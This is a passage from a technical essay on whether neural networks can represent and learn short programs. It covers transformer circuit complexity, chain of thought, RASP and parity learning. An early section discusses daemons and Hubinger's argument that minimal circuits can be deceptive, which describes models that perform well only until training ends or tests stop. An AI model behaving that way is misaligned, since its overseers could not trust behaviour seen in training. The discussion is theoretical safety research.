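| Water and river bed | 20 | 500,000 | 500,020 |
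| The same, plus odd dates | 60 | 499,980 | 500,040 |

The text without the odd dates is better on these invented figures, although it fits the records less well. A person who reads it and learns that a dam holds back half the water will predict fewer floods after 50 mm of rain. The old records contain no dams, so a network trained only on them has no example of this effect to learn from.

In this scheme, people use their beliefs to generalise from old rivers to new ones. The final network only has to answer questions from the same pool as its training examples, which networks do fairly well. But if the text must be short enough for one person to read and use, the system is limited to roughly human performance. For longer texts, Christiano would have AI systems help people with the judging, through methods such as debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers. All this may be considerably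 harder than ordinary training.

A commenter on the proposal objected that rare failures could survive training. Suppose the final network learns from N human answers and then answers 10N questions, with a 1 in 10N chance of a disastrous answer each time. It would get through training without one about 90 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one in use would be about 63 per cent. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only average quality and that rare failures need a separate remedy, but argued that without the method people wouldn't know which answers are good, so they couldn't test for bad ones. That is a fair defence of the proposal as one component of a safe system, but the network might still answer well only for reasons of its own.

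### Penalising size or running time

The agents in the universal prior depend on unlimited computation, so one natural response is to penalize computation. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asks whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon, his term for an agent that predicts well only because this serves its own goals and that may stop predicting well when that no longer serves them.

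He suspects that the smallest circuit that solves a problem contains no daemon. A daemon needs gates to work out whether it should predict well. A circuit with the answer "yes" built in solves the problem equally well without those gates, and it can't later switch to predicting badly. This is difficult to prove, because someone may have scrambled the daemon's circuit cryptographically. No efficient procedure could then find the gates to remove, so a smaller circuit may exist that no one can construct.

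The intuition works for small circuits but not for short programs because a repeated step adds to a circuit's size every time it is repeated, but to a program's length only once. A loop that tries 2^40 plans takes a few lines of text, but a circuit needs separate gates for every pass, more than a trillion in all. Preferring short programs therefore favours general methods that search for an answer, while preferring small circuits favours having the answers built in, as long as they don't take up more gates than the search. Preferring small circuits also differs from preferring fast programs, because a huge table of answers needs only one quick lookup but an enormous number of gates.

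Levin's compromise between length and running time would do little to rule out a daemon. Checking whether training has ended might add one per cent to the running time, which at one bit per doubling adds a penalty of only about 0.014 bits. In a circuit, the same check increases the size by every gate it uses.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger answers Christiano's question by arguing that even the smallest circuit can produce deceptive behaviour. He assumes that there is a set of tasks, such as "classify this image using these training examples", for which the smallest circuit with a given average performance first searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it. He also assumes that the search finds a deceptive policy on at least one of these tasks.

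Hubinger then joins all the tasks into one. Each run of the joined task starts in a randomly chosen original task and never leaves it, and the rewards stay the same. The expected reward on the joined task is therefore the average reward over the original tasks, and a circuit reaches the required level on the joined task exactly when it reaches that average. The same circuit is the smallest in both cases. The smallest circuit for the joined task therefore behaves deceptively, because it runs a deceptive policy whenever the deceptive case comes up.

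The circuit itself does search for a good policy, but the smallest circuit that can run this search need not search for the smallest policy. The benefit of the size limit therefore applies only to the outer circuit. Hubinger leaves open whether some training objective could extend the limit to the policy the circuit finds.

As a commenter on Hubinger's post noticed, the proof uses no property of deception and would work for any other kind of behaviour, so its conclusion about deception depends entirely on its assumptions. Another commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would learn policies at all when it could have good ones built in. Hubinger replied that built-in policies take up more space with every additional task, while a learning method stays the same size, so with enough tasks the smallest circuit must be one that learns. This is plausible for a very large and varied set of tasks,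 but it doesn't show that the learned policies would be deceptive. Hubinger's main evidence for that is the argument that selecting for short programs favours agents with simple goals of their own.

A smaller example from the discussion of Christiano's question involves no learning. Suppose a circuit has to predict what a person will say after thinking for n minutes, where n is at most ten. The straightforward design simulates all ten minutes and selects the result for minute n. A circuit that always reports the result for minute ten needs no selector, so it uses fewer gates. If the person has resolved not to use the extra minutes to change any answer that might come up in training, the smaller circuit passes every test. On other questions, the person can use the extra time to give whatever answer suits them. The pressure to save gates creates this flaw, but only a scheming person would exploit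 it.

It is also unclear how far either measure applies to trained networks. Joe Carlsmith complains that discussions of this topic are often vague about what simplicity means and in what sense training selects for it, and notes that Hubinger measures it by the length of the code needed to write the algorithm down. Christiano thinks that almost all realistic learning methods favor simplicity, for instance because networks reuse weights. A plain feedforward network of fixed size performs the same number of operations on every input whatever it has learned, so ordinary training does not directly penalize a daemon's extra reasoning.

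## Which programs can a neural network represent?

The second and third premises of the objection are that training searches over circuits, and that circuits either cannot express the short program or need a lot of resources to express it. One can test much of this without training a network, by checking whether some setting of its weights makes it compute what a given program computes. The answer varies considerably between architectures.

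### Any efficient program, up to a fixed length

A feedforward network can imitate any Boolean circuit gate by gate. If x and y are 0 or 1, then max(0, x + y − 1) is their AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y) is their OR, and 1 − x is NOT x. Each AND or OR therefore takes one unit that replaces negative values with zero. If a later gate needs a value, one extra unit in each layer between carries it forward. A circuit with s gates, n inputs and depth d becomes a network with at most about (s + n) × d units. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, call the equivalence between feedforward networks and Boolean circuits folklore.

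Circuits can in turn simulate programs. A computer's run can be drawn as a grid, with a column for each memory cell and a new row after each step. On a Turing machine, each cell's content after a step depends only on that cell and its two neighbours before the step, so a small block of gates can compute it, and the same block works everywhere in the grid. A run of t steps reaches a number of cells proportional to t, so a number of blocks proportional to t² reproduces the whole run. If a program's running time on inputs of length n grows like n^c, the size of its circuit grows at most like n^(2c). This applies to every program that computer scientists call efficient, with a separate circuit for each input length.

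The circuit repeats the loop's body for each pass, which is also why the loop over 2^40 plans was so large as a circuit. If a loop runs 1,000 times and its body takes 500 gates, the circuit may need 500,000 gates, and a network without shared weights stores separate numbers for each copy of the body. If the number of passes depends on the input, the circuit needs enough copies for the worst case.

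Chatterjee and Sudijono show that a huge network can have a short description. They define a small language with variables, addition, comparisons and for-loops. For every program in it and every bound N, they construct a feedforward network that agrees with the program on all inputs up to N. Their test for primes tries every product i × j with both factors between 2 and n, or 998,001 products for n = 1,000, so the network for it is huge. But its weights repeat, so one can store each repeated stretch once, with a count. The description takes at most on the order of L³V² ln B bits, where L is the number of statements, V the number of variables and B the largest value that occurs. Raising N from a thousand to a million only about doubles that bound.

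They also prove that if a learner picks the network with the shortest description that fits m randomly chosen numbers up to N, its error rate on new numbers is at most on the order of (ln N)/m. Always answering "not prime" is wrong only about 1/ln N of the time, so the guarantee becomes informative when m is well above (ln N)², which is 191 for N = 1,000,000. However, the language used to describe the networks has loops, one of the main advantages of programs, because a description can include an instruction to repeat a stretch of weights 1,000 times.

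### What a fixed number of layers allows

A network built like this accepts inputs only up to the chosen limit. By contrast, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) stress in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that the length of the input is not one of a transformer's parameters. In practice the context window limits the input to, for instance, 256,000 tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), but the mathematical model has no limit. So a transformer is uniform in the sense used here, and it's wrong to describe it as a separate circuit for each length.

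A transformer's number of layers stays fixed as its input grows. If we draw its computation as a circuit for each input length n, the circuits get wider as n grows, but no deeper. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) makes this precise with a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve it. These circuits can use AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs, as well as threshold gates, which check whether at least (or at most) k of their inputs are 1. *Uniform* TC⁰ also requires that a single program, using memory proportional to log n, can print the circuit for every n.

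Their theorem places every transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision within uniform TC⁰. Logarithmic precision means that each number in the network has at most c · log n bits, for some constant c. For an input of a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20. The proof rests on two observations:

- A number with c · log n bits has at most n^c possible values. Any function of it therefore fits into a table with n^c rows, and a circuit of depth 3 can look up the answer.
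- Attention has to add up n numbers, and threshold gates can do this in constant depth.

A transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d, where a is the depth needed for one such addition. With 100 layers, the depth is 903 + 200a, whether the input has ten tokens or ten million.

The assumption about precision is not very restrictive, since *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone could compute with. Transformers become weaker if precision stays constant as inputs grow, which is closer to how real hardware works. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, they then fall into AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without threshold gates. Circuits in AC⁰ can't determine whether most of their input bits are 1.

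TC⁰ is a fairly broad class. It includes integer multiplication, division and sorting, as *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes. It also includes parity, because a circuit can count the ones and look up the answer. Addition is no harder than multiplication, so the TC⁰ limit can't explain the digit-addition mistakes that Chollet used as his example. But the theorem gives only an upper bound. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a matching result, that transformers can solve everything in TC⁰, but it lets the width of the network grow with the input.

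### Tracking five cups

The standard example of a problem beyond this limit is a shell game. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the fifth, and each instruction swaps the cups in two positions. A short loop finds the ball:

```
p = 5
for i, j in swaps:
    if p == i: p = j
    elif p == j: p = i
return p
```

A ball that starts in position 5 ends up in position 3 after the swaps (1, 3), (3, 5) and (4, 2). If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends up in position 1. Counting how often each swap occurs is therefore not enough to locate the ball, though counting was enough to compute parity.

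Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, explain why the number five matters. Composing permutations of up to four objects can be split into a few stages in which order no longer matters, so constant depth is enough. With five objects this is impossible, and David Barrington proved in 1989 that the problem is then as hard as any in the class NC¹. These are the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve with two-input gates and depth proportional to log n. The cup problem is in NC¹ because one can combine the swaps in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps.

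If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track the cups for sequences of every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would therefore be the same class. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it. Even the weaker claim that some problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside uniform TC⁰ is unproved. The claim that such transformers can't track the cups therefore depends on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and it is an overstatement without that condition.

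The problem also arises in less artificial tasks. Merrill and colleagues show that chess contains it. If each move is written only as a starting square and a target square, a sequence of 12 moves can swap two pieces and put everything else back, so a model that can always determine the final position can also track the cups. Running Python code and following who holds which coin in a story also contain the problem. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses permutations as its test case because any other task in this family can be converted into one about permutations.

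The limit also applies only when one network must handle inputs of every length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for n items, where the brackets mean rounding up. So 29 layers can handle 64 swaps, and 77 layers can handle 262,144. A user who never needs more swaps than that would not notice the limit, provided the weights were right.

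Adding layers helps far more than widening them. The same paper proves that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on sequences of even permutations of five objects and recorded the longest sequence on which they stayed at least 95 per cent accurate. Their fitted curves give a maximum length of about 23 for a network with 6 layers and a width of 512. Doubling the width raises this to about 30, while quadrupling the depth instead raises it to about 310. On the fitted curve for depth, each doubling of the length requires 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the theorem.

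### Recurrence and repeated layers

A recurrent network has no such difficulty, because it can store p in its state and update it after every swap. Merrill and colleagues state the standard result for a network with one layer and logarithmic precision that computes

hᵢ = sgn(A hᵢ₋₁ + B xᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the state after item i, xᵢ is the item, A and B are fixed matrices, and sgn replaces each number with its sign. Such a network can recognise every regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. The shell game needs five states, one for each position of the ball.

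Recurrence alone isn't enough, however. S4 and Mamba, two recurrent designs proposed as alternatives to transformers, leave out the sgn so that they can be trained in parallel. Without it, item j contributes A^(i−j) B xⱼ to the state after item i, and a constant-depth circuit can compute all these contributions in parallel and add them. Mamba's matrices vary with the input, but they are diagonal, so their products reduce to products of ordinary numbers. Both therefore stay within TC⁰, and if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, they can't track the cups at all lengths either. Letting the whole matrix A depend on the input restores this ability, even without sgn.

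Recurrent networks can in principle represent programs with many more than five states. Siegelmann and Sontag proved in 1992 that recurrent networks with rational weights can compute anything a Turing machine can. But their proof relies on storing unlimited memory in a fixed number of state values, which requires numbers with unlimited digits. A network whose state is made up of 1,000 16-bit numbers can store at most 16,000 bits, however long it runs.

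Most language models aren't recurrent in this way because recurrence slows training. A network that needs hᵢ₋₁ before it can compute hᵢ has to read a training text one token at a time, while a transformer processes all of it at once. In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They also mentioned, without evidence, that these limits might help learning by narrowing the hypothesis class. That would be consistent with Sutskever's defence of circuits, in which the value of a class of models depends partly on how easily one can search it.

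A compromise is to apply the same layers several times. For an input of n items, Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 construction runs a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, then applies nine final layers. The resulting network recognises any given regular language at every input length. For 1,024 items, it is 89 layers deep but stores the weights of only 17. The theorem assumes at least logarithmic precision, attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, and a small change to how each layer normalises its input.

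Repeated layers can also determine whether a path connects two points in a network of n points. The transformer starts with a record of which pairs of points are directly connected. In each round, it checks whether a third point links each pair through paths it has already found, which doubles the length of the paths it can detect. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 points. But the construction needs n³ blank tokens, or a billion for 1,000 points, so it shows little beyond the fact that a transformer can represent this program.

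*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) explains that each pass through a repeated block of layers adds the same amount of depth to the equivalent circuit. About log n passes are therefore not enough for some problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time, such as solving systems of linear equations exactly, unless another widely believed conjecture is false.

### Chain of thought

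Language models use a different kind of loop when they write intermediate text and read it back before they answer. In the shell game, a model can write the ball's position after each swap. To write the next position, it needs only the previous position and the next swap, and a few layers can look up both. For 1,000 swaps, it writes 1,000 positions using the same number of layers.

The same idea works for any Turing machine. At each step, the model writes down the machine's new state, the symbol that the machine writes and the direction in which it moves along its memory tape. The model can't store the tape, but Kolaitis and Sengupta describe how it can work out what the tape contains:

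1. It adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's current place on the tape.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the machine was in that place.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

Attention can do each of these by averaging over earlier tokens or picking one of them out. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, derive from a construction of this kind how much the number of written steps matters. Let CoT(t) be the problems that some transformer solves with t(n) written steps, and TIME(t) those that a Turing machine solves in a number of steps proportional to t(n). Then, apart from logarithmic factors on the right,

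TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²)

A transformer can recognise every regular language, including the shell game, if it takes a number of steps proportional to n. If the number of steps can be any polynomial in n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

The left half of the formula assumes precision of order log(n + t), attention that spreads equally over the best matches, positions that attend only to earlier ones, and a slightly generalised normalisation. The precision requirement is mild, because the logarithm of a billion steps is only about 30. The assumption about attention seemed a more serious departure from real models, which use softmax and so give every position at least a little weight. But Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers with chain of thought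 can also carry out any computation, provided that for general inputs the model also encodes how far apart two positions are.

A short chain of thought adds almost nothing to what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that transformers remain in TC⁰ when the number of steps is proportional to log n. This is because so few tokens can form only polynomially many different texts, and a circuit can check all of them in parallel. With two symbols and 20 steps, for example, there are about a million texts. If the usual conjecture holds, repeating a block of layers log n times therefore achieves more than writing log n tokens.

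*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for every well-behaved r(n) ≥ n and every ε > 0, some problems can be solved with on the order of r(n)^(1+ε) written steps but not with on the order of r(n). The formula above, combined with the classical theorem that Turing machines can do more with more time, gives a cruder result that requires raising the number of steps to the ninth power. Le and colleagues sharpen this by appending meaningless symbols to the input, so that the same number of steps is smaller relative to the input's length. If a small increase in steps never helped, repeating this argument would show that a large increase didn't help either, which would contradict the cruder result.

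This theorem doesn't depend on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. For a similar reason, we can show that chain of thought makes transformers more powerful without assuming any conjecture. The right half of the formula implies that a transformer that answers at once can do no more than a Turing machine can in roughly n² steps, and some problems in P take longer than that. However, no one has proved that tracking five cups is one of the problems that need the extra steps.

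### RASP and Tracr

The results so far concern whole classes of problems. For a particular task, it's more useful to have a language in which one can write down what a transformer would do. Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced one in 2021 called RASP, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, define a recent dialect. Every variable in RASP holds one value for each position of the input. Parity looks like this:

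```
everyone = select(1, 1, ==)
share = aggregate(everyone, bits)
ones = share * length
parity = ones % 2
```

The first line compares a value at each position with a value at every position and records which pairs match. Both values are always 1 here, so every position selects all positions. The second line gives each position the average of `bits` over the positions it selected. For the input 1011, that is 0.75. The third line multiplies this average by the length to get the number of ones, 3, and the last line takes the remainder after division by 2, which is 1. The first two lines describe one attention head, the unit that performs attention within a layer. The last two lines work on each position separately, as the small feedforward networks in a transformer do.

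The four lines work for any length without a loop, because the counting happens in parallel. RASP allows the last line because it permits any function of a single position's values, but a feedforward network of fixed size can't keep switching between 0 and 1 as the count rises indefinitely. This is why the hand-built parity network needed one more unit for every additional bit. The 2025 paper by Merrill and Sabharwal resolves this by showing that seven transformer layers can use attention to compute the remainder for any whole number no larger than the current position.

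Dialects of RASP can differ greatly in what they permit. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that a version restricted to true-or-false values has exactly the same power as decoders (transformers in which each position can draw only on earlier ones) that attend to a single position at a time and have no information about positions. That version can't express parity. C-RASP, a version with counting, can express more, but it too stays within TC⁰. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, neither version can express the five-line loop for the cups.

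In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues published Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights without any training. It gives each variable its own coordinates in the list of numbers that the network keeps for each position. Each pair of `select` and `aggregate` operations becomes an attention head, and each operation on single positions becomes a feedforward network. The user must specify the vocabulary and maximum input length in advance, so a compiled model handles a limited range of inputs even if the program has no limit. Tracr shows that weights can hold an explicit program with named variables, but not whether training ever produces such weights. Huang and colleagues study that question by translating trained transformers into RASP.

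### Which networks are only circuits

The claim that networks are "only circuits" combines two complaints: that a network handles only one input length, and that it performs a fixed number of steps. The table separates them.

| Architecture | Same weights for all lengths | Steps in sequence for n items | What it can represent | Five cups at every length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | no | fixed | any efficient program, up to a chosen length | no |
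| Transformer that answers at once | yes | fixed | at most uniform TC⁰ | no, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| S4 and Mamba | yes | fixed, once computed in parallel | at most uniform TC⁰ | no, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| Recurrent network with sgn | yes | n | at least all regular languages | yes |
| Transformer with layers repeated about log₂ n times | yes | about log n | at least all regular languages | yes |
| Transformer with polynomially many written steps | yes | polynomial in n | exactly P | yes |

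Both complaints apply to plain feedforward networks. Only the second applies to a transformer that answers immediately, and it matters only for problems that need many sequential steps. Ignoring the limit of its context window, neither applies to a language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. These written steps also resemble a program in that each token is a discrete symbol, although the computation that chooses each token still uses matrices of decimals.

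The claim that networks can't represent the short program is therefore false for the systems that people now use most. The claim that they need much more computation to run it is better supported. A model with 10 billion weights that uses all of them for every token performs about 10 billion multiplications per token. Tracking 1,000 swaps in writing would take it about 10 trillion multiplications, while the loop needs at most 2,000 comparisons.

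## Does gradient descent find the short program when one exists?

Even when some setting of a network's weights implements a short program, training may never find it. Gradient descent reaches that setting only if the slope of the error leads there from random starting weights, and for some very short programs it doesn't.

### Parity on a hidden subset of bits

Suppose each string's label is the parity of some of its bits, and the learner doesn't know which ones. The hand-built parity network solves this task if the irrelevant bits get a weight of zero, so a suitable network exists. There is also a fast way to find the relevant bits, because each labelled example gives an equation about which bits are relevant. For strings of four bits, let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Sums are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0.

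| String | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | s₁ + s₂ = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 0111 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 |
| 1111 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 |

Adding the second and third equations gives s₄ = 0, and adding the third and fourth gives s₁ = 1. The first equation then gives s₂ = 0 and the second gives s₃ = 1, so bits 1 and 3 count. This method is called Gaussian elimination. For strings of 50 bits, 60 random examples are nearly always enough, and the method adds one equation to another at most about 3,000 times.

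Gradient descent works with averages over examples, and here the averages contain almost no information. Among all 16 four-bit strings, the label is 1 for half of those that start with 1 and half of those that start with 0. The first bit alone is therefore no more useful for predicting the label than the second, which doesn't affect the label. A nearly correct answer also scores no better than a wrong one. Bit 1 alone matches the labels of 8 strings out of 16, and so does the parity of bits 2 and 4.

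One can calculate how weak the signal is. With labels written as +1 and −1, the slope of the squared error for a single weight is

2 · E[f(x) · g(x)] − 2 · E[y · g(x)]

Here f(x) is the network's output, g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with the weight, y is the label, and E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the hidden subset. The squares of E[y · g(x)] for all 2^d possible subsets of d bits always add up to E[g(x)²], so for a typical subset this term is only about 2^(−d/2) times the typical size of g(x). For 50 bits the ratio is 3 × 10^(−8), and random variation between examples hides the term unless the average covers about 10^15 of them.

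*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) reports a 2017 proof that the gradient is essentially the same whichever parity is the target. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) states that exponentially small noise in the gradient is enough to make gradient descent fail, while the same amount of noise in the labels would not stop Gaussian elimination.

These arguments concern typical subsets, so they leave open whether some particular parity is easy to learn, such as the parity of all the bits, which the three-line loop computes. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that in networks with one hidden layer, gradient descent with a little added noise learns nothing useful about any fixed parity above a minimal size.

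The difficulty depends on the inputs being uniformly random. If each bit is instead 1 three times out of four, the label in the four-bit example is 1 for a quarter of the strings that start with a 1 and three quarters of those that start with a 0, so bit 1 correlates with the label while bit 2 still doesn't. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) analyses a case where the relevant bits correlate with the label in this way. The first gradient step produces units that add up only those bits, and later steps combine the units into the parity, much as in the hand-built network. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for labels that depend on several parities at once. But biased bits help only with small subsets. When each bit is 1 three times out of four, each additional bit in the subset halves the correlation, so for 21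 bits it is about one in a million.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* also proves that training can learn parities on uniform inputs, given small batches of examples and carefully chosen initial weights. In work of this kind, however, the initial weights already encode a learning algorithm such as row reduction, so training runs that algorithm rather than discovering it.

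### Gradient descent against constraint solvers

Parity might be an unusual case. Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016), in *TerpreT*, compared gradient descent with other search methods on a wider range of small programs. TerpreT is a language in which a researcher describes an interpreter, leaves blanks where the program should be and supplies pairs of inputs and outputs. It translates this single description for four methods, so all of them search the same programs:

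- Gradient descent replaces each blank with a set of probabilities for its possible values, runs the interpreter on these mixtures and adjusts the probabilities.
- Integer linear programming treats the blanks as whole-number unknowns in a system of linear constraints.
- An SMT solver turns the whole problem into a logical formula and looks for values that make it true.
- Sketch is a tool that programming-language researchers built for filling holes in unfinished programs.

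Gaunt and colleagues set three tasks in each of four kinds of program: Turing machines, Boolean circuits, a simple assembly language, and blocks of instructions joined by jumps. Each task had 5 to 16 examples. Each of the three solvers ran once per task, for up to four hours, while gradient descent usually ran 2,400 times per task with varying settings and starting points. The table includes two of the tasks: subtracting 1 from a binary number on a Turing machine, and building a full adder, the circuit that adds two bits and a carry.

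| Method | Tasks solved, of 12 | Subtracting 1 | Full adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 6 | 2% of runs, or 25% with the best settings | no run |
| Integer linear programming | 8 | 192 seconds | 38 seconds |
| SMT solver | 8 | 1.6 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
| Sketch | 12 | 3.3 seconds | 3.5 seconds |

A simpler puzzle in the same paper shows how gradient descent gets stuck. A ring of K bits has one bit fixed at 0, and each pair of neighbours must have even parity, so the only solution is all zeros. Suppose a stretch of the ring has settled on ones. Neighbours inside the stretch agree, but at each edge a bit with a probability of one half of being 1 sits between a 0 and a 1. Moving that bit either way improves the match with one neighbour as much as it worsens the match with the other, so the slope is zero for every bit even though the answer is wrong. The puzzle has at least 2^((K−1)/2)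 such traps. Plain gradient descent solved it in every run for 4 bits, 53 per cent of runs for 8, 14 per cent for 16 and none for 32. With the best of 100 settings, it solved the puzzle for 64 bits but never for 128.

Gradient descent succeeded more often when it had more gates and wires than it needed. The smallest full adder in this setup has 5 gates and 4 wires, and every run at that size failed. With 30 gates and 8 wires, 45 per cent of runs succeeded, and the unneeded gates could be deleted afterwards. The same change increased Sketch's solving time from about 4 seconds to about 90. The gradient descent results fit Sutskever's later preference for large circuits over small ones. They also mean that gradient descent does worst when the search space has room only for the shortest program, which is the program it should find in theory.

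These results are ten years old and concern tiny programs. The solvers weren't a workable way to search for programs of useful size either, since none of the four methods found a program that merges two sorted lists, even in 40 hours.

### A network that learns as well as any short learning algorithm

If gradient descent can't learn parity but row reduction can, perhaps a network could discover row reduction. Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, construct a network that does this, in a sense. It arranges its data in a grid and applies one small block of weights to every 3 × 3 patch of the grid, then applies the same block again in the next layer, and so on. Like the repeated block of gates that simulates a Turing machine, a suitable block of weights can carry out one of the machine's steps per layer. Training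 goes as follows:

1. Choose the weights of the shared block at random from a small set of values.
2. Go through the training examples once. Each gradient step writes one example into a separate memory layer and leaves the shared block unchanged.
3. For a new input, let the shared block run over the stored examples and the input. If the block happens to encode row reduction, it works out the hidden subset and returns the correct label.
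4. Start again with new random weights, many times, and keep the network that does best on a separate set of examples.

Goel and colleagues prove that this procedure, with enough restarts, does nearly as well as any learning algorithm that a Turing machine of constant size can run in polynomial time. The proof depends on sharing the weights. The shared block has a fixed number of weights, however large the network is, so the chance of guessing them doesn't shrink as the data grow. Without sharing, the number of weights to guess would grow with the data and the running time.

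Each attempt succeeds with probability at least s^(−c·s²), where s is the number of states of the Turing machine and c is a constant. Even if c were 1, the guarantee for a ten-state machine would require about 10^100 attempts. This number is a constant in the same sense as the factor 2^ℓ in Levin search. The network also needs at least as many layers as the learning algorithm takes steps, up to a constant factor. Goel and colleagues say that the constants are far too large for practical use.

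The construction supports the objection more than it rebuts it, because gradient descent only memorises the examples and blind guessing finds the program. Goel and colleagues suspect that some exhaustive search is unavoidable for such problems.

They also note that if one-way functions exist, no efficient learning method can always match the best network of polynomial size. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography relies on them. If they exist, Sutskever's claim that training finds the best small circuit can be true only for some kinds of data, which is roughly what he concedes.

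### Length generalisation as a test

High accuracy on inputs like the training examples is weak evidence that training has found a short program, because a large table of special cases can be just as accurate. Longer inputs are a better test. A network trained to compute parity on 50 bits should still be right on 500 if it has learned the rule, but should fail soon after 50 if it has learned special cases.

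In 2022, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues ran this test on tasks sorted by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks them by the memory they require, from a fixed number of states to a stack to a tape. Recurrent networks handled longer inputs on tasks that need only a fixed number of states, but the harder tasks required networks with an added stack or tape. Parity needs only two states, and recurrent networks can learn it despite the hardness results above, probably because the training examples include strings of one or two bits, which reveal the rule.

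Transformers don't fit this ranking. They fail on longer strings for parity but succeed for majority (whether a string has more a's than b's), which no machine with a fixed number of states can decide. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* that the most predictive theory so far is based on RASP. Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks with a simple program in a restricted version of RASP. Xinting Huang, Andy Yang and others made this precise in 2025 with C-RASP. The resulting hypothesis is that transformers generalise to longer inputs on a task if and only if a C-RASP program can express it.

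A C-RASP program forms true-or-false statements about each position, counts how many positions so far satisfy a statement, and compares sums of such counts. For example, majority is `#[a] > #[b]`. The four-line RASP program for parity took the remainder after division by 2, an operation C-RASP lacks. No C-RASP program computes parity for all lengths, so the hypothesis correctly predicts that transformers fail on it.

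Yang, Veseli and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for the hypothesis in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026). They found a procedure that decides whether C-RASP can express a given regular language, and applied it to 125 regular languages. For each language, they trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols to predict the state of a finite-state machine after every symbol, then tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for the languages in C-RASP but collapsed for the others, usually soon after length 50.

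Two of these languages look almost the same. One contains all strings made by joining the blocks ab and bbaa in any order, and the other uses ab and aabb. C-RASP can express the first but not the second, and transformers generalise very differently on the two. Counting explains the difference. Let the balance be the number of a's so far minus the number of b's. In the first language, the balance goes below zero only inside a bbaa block, where it always falls to −1 and then to −2. Falls to −1 and falls to −2 must therefore be equally common, and a program can detect any error by comparing their counts. In the second language, an ab block raises the balance to 1 and an aabb block raises it to 1 and then 2, so the counts needn't match. The valid string aabbaabb and the invalid string abaababb even have the same number of a's and the same number of b's at every balance.

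Yang and colleagues gave the transformers favourable conditions. They chose the network size that did best on the longest strings, tried up to 1,000 random initialisations until five fitted the training lengths perfectly, and plotted the best of those. They also removed the position information that transformers normally receive. The failures are more convincing because even the best of many attempts failed. The successes show that training can find the general rule, but not that a typical training run will.

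The theory behind the hypothesis is about an idealised learner, not gradient descent. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that the guarantee for C-RASP assumes such a learner and describes what happens in the limit, as the training lengths keep growing. The guarantee includes no bound on how long the training strings have to be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for C-RASP as a whole, the required length grows faster than any computable function of the program's size, so no general bound can be computed. Two programs can agree on all strings up to an enormous length and then differ, as the Fermat test and trial division do on a smaller scale. For a fragment called C-RASP₊, which can add counts but not subtract them, the required length is at most exponential in the program's size. This fragment can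 express exactly what transformers of fixed precision can.

There was also some evidence against the hypothesis. Consider the strings that contain an even number of a's, but at most 2k of them. For any fixed k, C-RASP can express this limited version of parity by listing the permitted counts:

`#[a] = 0 or #[a] = 2 or … or #[a] = 2k`

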